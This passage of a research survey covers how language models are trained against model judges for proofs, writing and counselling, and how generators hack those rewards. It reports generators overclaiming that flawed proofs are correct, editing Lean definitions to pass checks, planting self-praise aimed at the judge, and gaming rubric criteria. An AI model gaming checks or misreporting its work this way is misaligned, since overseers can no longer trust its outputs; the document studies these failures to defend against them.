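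Kong and colleagues also trained two judges from the same starting model, rewarding one for its verdicts alone and the other for its reasons too. On 94 held-out proofs, the judge rewarded for both rejected 72.1% of the invalid ones, compared with 67.3% for the other, a difference of a few proofs at most. DeepSeek saw no such gain in grading accuracy. The results may differ because Kong and colleagues' second checker could see the experts' list of errors, so it could also mark a judge down for missing one.

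### Rewarding the generator for admitting errors

When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and grade it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate judge easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that an accurate self-assessment paid:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

self-assessment score = (1 − |generator's grade − judge's grade|) × meta-verification score

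The format term works as before. The proof score is the judge's grade for the proof. The self-assessment score is the product of two scores, one for how closely the generator's grade for its own proof matches the judge's, and one for whether the faults the generator reported are real. By this stage the judge had also learned to do the meta-verifier's job, so one model supplied all the scores.

If the self-critique gets full marks for any faults it reports, the reward works out as follows:

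| Judge's grade for the proof | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the generator gets a reward of 0 if it claims success and 0.24 if it admits the failure. It gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers.

A larger weight on self-assessment would be risky because it would increase the reward for giving up. *V1* (2026), which trains one model both to write programs and to judge them, warns that the model can collapse into writing empty programs, because they are easy to recognise as wrong. Under DeepSeek's formula, an empty proof with an honest self-assessment earns a reward of 0.24. If the generator solves a problem one time in ten and correctly diagnoses half of its failures, sincere attempts earn about 0.21 on average, slightly less than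 giving up. If it solves the problem two times in ten, they earn about 0.30. With equal weights, giving up would earn more until the generator solved a third of its attempts. Shao and colleagues do not describe their generator giving up in this way.

### Labelling new proofs without people

The generator's mistakes became subtler as it improved, and mathematicians needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the grading:

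1. The judge writes many independent critiques of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports faults several times. The critique counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques give the lowest grade that any critique gave, the proof gets that grade. If no critique holds up, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to a mathematician.

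The method relies on it being easier to check a reported fault than to find one. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figures.

The new labels went into training the next judge, whose scores then trained the next generator. Each generator started from the weights of the latest judge, and from the second round each judge started from a model that combined proof writing and judging.

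Repeated checking catches faults that the judge finds only occasionally. If each critique has a 5% chance of spotting an error, 64 independent critiques all miss it about 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time. Kong and colleagues tested repeated checking with eight checks per proof, failing the proof if any check rejected it. Their judge then rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs, up from 77.0%, and accepted 79.4% of valid ones, down from 81.4%.

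If the judge misses an error every time, running more checks won't catch it. A proof containing that error would get a label of 1, which would train the next judge to accept such proofs as correct. The meta-verifier wouldn't catch the error either, because it examines only the faults that a critique reports.

### Competition results in 2025

For the hardest competition problems, DeepSeek's model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then revised the highest-scoring proofs in the light of their critiques, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, estimate the cost at up to $3,000 per problem. Mathematicians graded the proofs that the model rated highest:

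| Competition | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with part marks for another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 out of 120 |

The first two scores were at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. These results are the strongest evidence that the judge's scores still tracked proof quality, because people did the final grading. Each fully solved problem also had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified real faults in its proofs for the other problems. Shao and colleagues also report steady gains from repeated revision on another set of olympiad problems, but they measured those gains with their own judge.

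*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used another DeepSeek model to grade each of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of 30 hard olympiad-style problems 64 times. The average score was 73.8, higher than the 61.9 from human graders. Giving a proof 0 whenever any of its 64 grades was 0 lowered the average to 57.7.

### What kept the loop sound

Dang and colleagues report results on the same 30 problems for an earlier system, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote, criticised and revised its proofs without special training. On 28 of them, the system produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks five times, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. They traced the failure to a loophole in the grading instructions. Human graders gave the system 24%. This is only loosely comparable with DeepSeek's 61.9%, because the underlying models also differ, but repeated checking was clearly not enough by itself.

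DeepSeek trained its judge on mathematicians' grades, which gave it information that the generator's own judgements could not supply. Rewards based on agreement lack such outside information. The human grades mattered most in the early rounds, but they also shaped the judge and meta-verifier that later replaced human grading.

The task also helped, because a single invalid step can make a proof fail. A critic can point to that step, and a second reader can check the complaint without solving the whole problem. Dang and colleagues' system also uses this property. It takes a doubtful claim out of a proof and tries to prove both the claim and its negation in a fresh context, where the surrounding argument can't make the claim look plausible. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 87.6% on the 30 problems, according to an automatic grader with reference solutions, for about $9 per problem.

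The meta-verifier checked the judge's complaints, which made it harder for the judge to earn rewards by inventing faults. Shao and colleagues did not train a generator without the meta-verifier, so we don't know how much it contributed.

Competition problems are also short and have well-understood standards of proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested model-based checkers on 21 research-level proofs. Three ordinary set-ups accepted flawed proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones. A stricter system that checked each step caught the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones.

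### Lean and the problem of translation

AI has since moved far beyond competition mathematics. By November 2026, it had helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in under three months, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). They included the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved it in 17 million lines of *Lean*, a programming language for mathematics.

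In Lean, a small program called the kernel judges proofs instead of the model. It accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a persuasive style doesn't help. But the kernel checks only the statement it receives, and somebody still has to establish that this statement means what mathematicians intended. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, and that other programs checked the proof.

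Small omissions in translating a statement into Lean can change its meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval that includes its endpoints) attains its maximum. A Lean version that omits the requirement that the set be non-empty is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. In a pilot study, 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

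Only some of these errors let a false success through. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements in which contributors have corrected 291 mistranslations. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Four of these were impossible to prove as written and seven were at least as hard as the original problems, leaving three that made the task too easy. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used a statement already in this collection. A generator has less chance to substitute an easier problem when other people wrote the statement in advance.

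Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not match the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. ChatGPT's Lean version used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

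Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but readers who want to rely on the written proof still have to check it separately.

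A generator can also exploit the software around Lean. During the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the pass rate rose sharply around step 80. The reward program checked that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit the definitions and commands around the theorem. The developers added a program that inspected the structure of each proof for such tricks and resumed training from step 80, which largely stopped the cheating.

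## Rubric judges for writing and conversation

Lean can check a proof by fixed rules, but no fixed rules can determine whether a short story is moving or a counsellor's reply is helpful. For such tasks, developers use a reward model trained on people's preferences or have a language model mark answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Generators trained on either kind of score tend to pick up habits that are harmless in one answer but become a problem when they appear in most answers.

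### How a rubric becomes a number

The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and each criterion has a weight. In the simplest formula, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also allow negative weights for undesirable features:

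reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives a weight of 5 to advising a doctor's visit, 3 to naming the likely cause, and −2 to recommending antibiotics without a test. An answer that only advises a doctor's visit scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. An empty answer scores 0.2, because it doesn't recommend antibiotics.

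### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

A high rubric score can mislead because the judge credited something the answer doesn't contain, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured these two problems separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

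Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the generator's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

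GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required points. In 35%, the judge treated an unstated point as if it were in the answer. In the rest, it accepted a related but different claim.

A better judge did not make up for missing criteria. Even when GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reward, strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward mentioning something, so adding claims could raise the score even if some were wrong. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so the test doesn't show which answers doctors or patients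 would prefer.

Running a panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the generator learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no such warning.

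Ordinary training mixes several judge biases, so it is hard to tell when hacking began or what caused it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a rubric judge, which lets them reproduce the hacking reliably and identify when it starts.

### Dynalize: adding penalties during training

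A reward model can capture qualities that nobody has managed to write down, but it also picks up accidental preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to correct these during training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. One was writing the next reply to a patient in counselling, with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. The other was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories.

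They compared training on the reward model alone with their method, Dynalize:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers and their reward-model scores.
2. It looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above average for their prompt, and describes them. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
3. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list.
4. A penalty leaves the list when no sampled answer triggers it any more.

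The reward is then:

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that leads by half a point has a 62% chance of being preferred, and one penalty cancels that lead.

Baldo and colleagues tested the models on outside benchmarks. In MindEval, a language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories out of 100.

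| | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, best → final | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench, best → final | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |
| Reward-model score late in training, counselling | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Reward-model score late in training, writing | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Dynalize produced lower reward-model scores but better results on both benchmarks. Its results also fell from their peak, though by much less. Some drop is expected even without reward hacking, because the highest of several noisy results is likely to be partly luck (the winner's curse).

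GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also rated the MindEval conversations, so it might have favoured models trained with those penalties. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. All three rated Dynalize higher late in training, by 0.45 to 0.64 points.

### "Okay", "galactic" and other habits

With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model never scored the generator's reasoning, but repeated phrases became more common there too. The share of reasoning traces that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the story prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

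Dynalize found 20 habits to penalise in counselling and 15 in creative writing. The counselling model asked several questions at once, gave patients lists of options and lectured them on how a technique works when they hadn't asked. The stories had villains who changed sides after one short speech, and ordinary characters who turned out to have cosmic importance, including a sheep that kept a continent from being destroyed.

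In one conversation, a patient said that irritation "kinda took over". The model trained on the reward model alone recapped the week at length and proposed three exercises for a family brunch that morning. The Dynalize model asked what the patient had done, said or felt as the irritation built up.

Over 90% of the first model's replies showed at least one of the 20 habits. Its replies averaged more than four each, while Dynalize's averaged fewer than two. That comparison favours Dynalize, because the same judge that counted the habits had penalised them in training. MindEval's ratings are more independent. The largest difference there was in how natural and unformulaic the replies were, where Dynalize scored 3.66 and the first model scored 2.52.

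### Retraining the reward model

Baldo and colleagues tested two other remedies in counselling. In the first, the generator held a conversation of up to four replies with a simulated patient, so that the reward model could detect and penalise repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

They then used the habits that Dynalize had found to retrain the reward model, adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred answer had a high score and triggered no penalties, while the rejected answer had at least one of the habits. Accuracy on test pairs rose only slightly, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a generator against the new reward model, its MindEval scores again rose and then fell.

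The new habits included curt sign-offs such as "Talk soon." and calling a patient's remarks "really useful". Baldo and colleagues describe the new habits as mostly different from the old ones, but both lists include stacked questions, long restatements and multiple-choice questions. Retraining therefore failed to remove some of the habits it targeted. Bukharin and colleagues had more success retraining reward models on attacks, but they too mainly delayed the hacking.

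Dynalize can act only after a habit has begun to spread, because it accepts a penalty only if the habit appears in answers to at least two of the 16 prompts in its sample. If a habit occurs at random in 1% of answers, a sample has about a 4% chance of meeting that condition. At 5%, the chance is 47%.

### Rubric Curriculum RL: one criterion at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) changes the rubric during training, before the generator has time to exploit it. The generator, Qwen3-4B, writes eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the same model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.

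Training starts with a single criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps, the researchers add another, such as plot, characters or dialogue. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally, so with five criteria each older one gets 12.5%. The researchers chose 100 steps after training separate models on one criterion each. Those models kept improving on their criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

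The method relies on a generation-verification gap, which Motwani and colleagues split into two parts for a choice between two stories:

gain = average difference in quality × (judge's chance of picking the better story − ½)

If two stories differ in quality by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, using the judge's pick gains 0.04 over choosing at random. The 70% is an average that gives more weight to pairs with larger differences. The gain turns negative if the generator develops a habit that makes the judge prefer worse stories.

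For comparison, they trained the same generator with a fixed rubric, under which the judge gives each story one overall score. The training reward climbed steadily, but the win rate against the original model stalled. On a measure of repeated phrases, where lower is better, the original model scored 11.51, the fixed-rubric model 13.58 and the curriculum model 7.52.

A few of the fixed-rubric stories also contained stray symbols. In one, a character "had covered small-town oddities for __+#—lost heirlooms, missing cats". Motwani and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but they do not show that the judge scored stories with such symbols higher. The symbols could also be a side effect of training that damaged the model's writing.

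Three professional annotators preferred the curriculum model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. They did not compare it with the fixed-rubric model, so the evidence on which part of the method helped comes from GPT-5.2's judgements on a set of story prompts:

| Training method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, overall score | 57.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% |
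| Curriculum, separate scores | 55.7% |
| Curriculum, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% |

For stories, most of the gain came from comparing answers in pairs. On HealthBench, most of it came from the curriculum, which improved the score by 13.4% alone and 14.6% with pairwise comparisons. The fixed rubric improved it by 8.3%. The researchers argue that health criteria, such as listing a treatment's side effects, are easy to check one answer at a time, whereas a story's plot is harder to score than to compare with another. The order of the criteria mattered little, since three random orders did at least as well as the planned one.

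### Qwen-AgentWorld: outputs that praised themselves

A generator can also write text addressed to the judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an AI agent's action, such as the text a terminal would print after a command. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the five ratings add up to a score between 5 and 25.

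The generator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the predictions more accurate. The team made three changes:

- For some of the training data, a program also checks the prediction and gives 25 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rubric and the program count in a ratio of 9 to 1.
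- The judge sorts the content by type and requires an exact match wherever only one output is possible. Self-praise there earns nothing.
- The system extracts the prediction from the rest of the output, so the judge never sees the generator's reasoning.

The program's check only weakly deters self-praise by itself. If the ratio applies to each answer, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, but self-praise that adds 3 points to the rubric score raises it by 2.7. The other two changes matter because they reduce how much self-praise can raise the reward.

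### Kimi K2: a critic that keeps learning from checkable tasks

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, judged its own answers during training. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model wrote several answers, and a critic version of the same model ranked them by comparing pairs. Moonshot had first trained the critic on a mix of public and in-house preference data.

The critic used three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics covered clarity, conversational engagement and objectivity, and human annotators wrote others for particular types of request. A third set, aimed at reward hacking, banned opening with praise for the user or the question and banned explaining why the answer is good. The second ban covers the kind of self-praise that appeared in Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions.

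Moonshot also kept training the critic throughout reinforcement learning. The training data included the generator's latest attempts at problems with checkable answers, along with the verified results. Unlike a frozen judge, the critic therefore kept receiving outside evidence about the current generator's work. The hope is that better judgement on checkable problems carries over to essays and advice.

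Moonshot's published results don't test that hope directly. Kimi K2 won 85% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which a language model judges, but all of its training contributed to that score. Moonshot also warns that the model may sound more certain than it should, because the rubrics discourage disclaimers such as "this may not be accurate" and favour a single clear answer.

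Correct verdicts alone may also be a poor training signal for a judge. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that a judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing. When the models they tested picked the answer people preferred, the written reasons were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In mathematics, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

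A critique counted as flawed if it did not match the main points of a human critique, so some flawed critiques may have found a real fault that the person overlooked. The researchers then also rewarded judges when their reasons matched the human ones, and these judges became more accurate than those trained on verdicts alone. DeepSeek's meta-verifier addresses the same weakness in judges of proofs.

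### Goblins in ChatGPT

Such habits can also reach products that millions of people use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A single example in an answer was harmless, as with the stock phrases in Anthropic's first constitutional model.

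ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained creature words such as "goblin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with creature words. OpenAI does not say what kind of judge produced that reward.

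The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many examples of these words in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Outputs from reinforcement learning can end up in such data, so a later model can pick up a habit without training on the reward that encouraged it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them.
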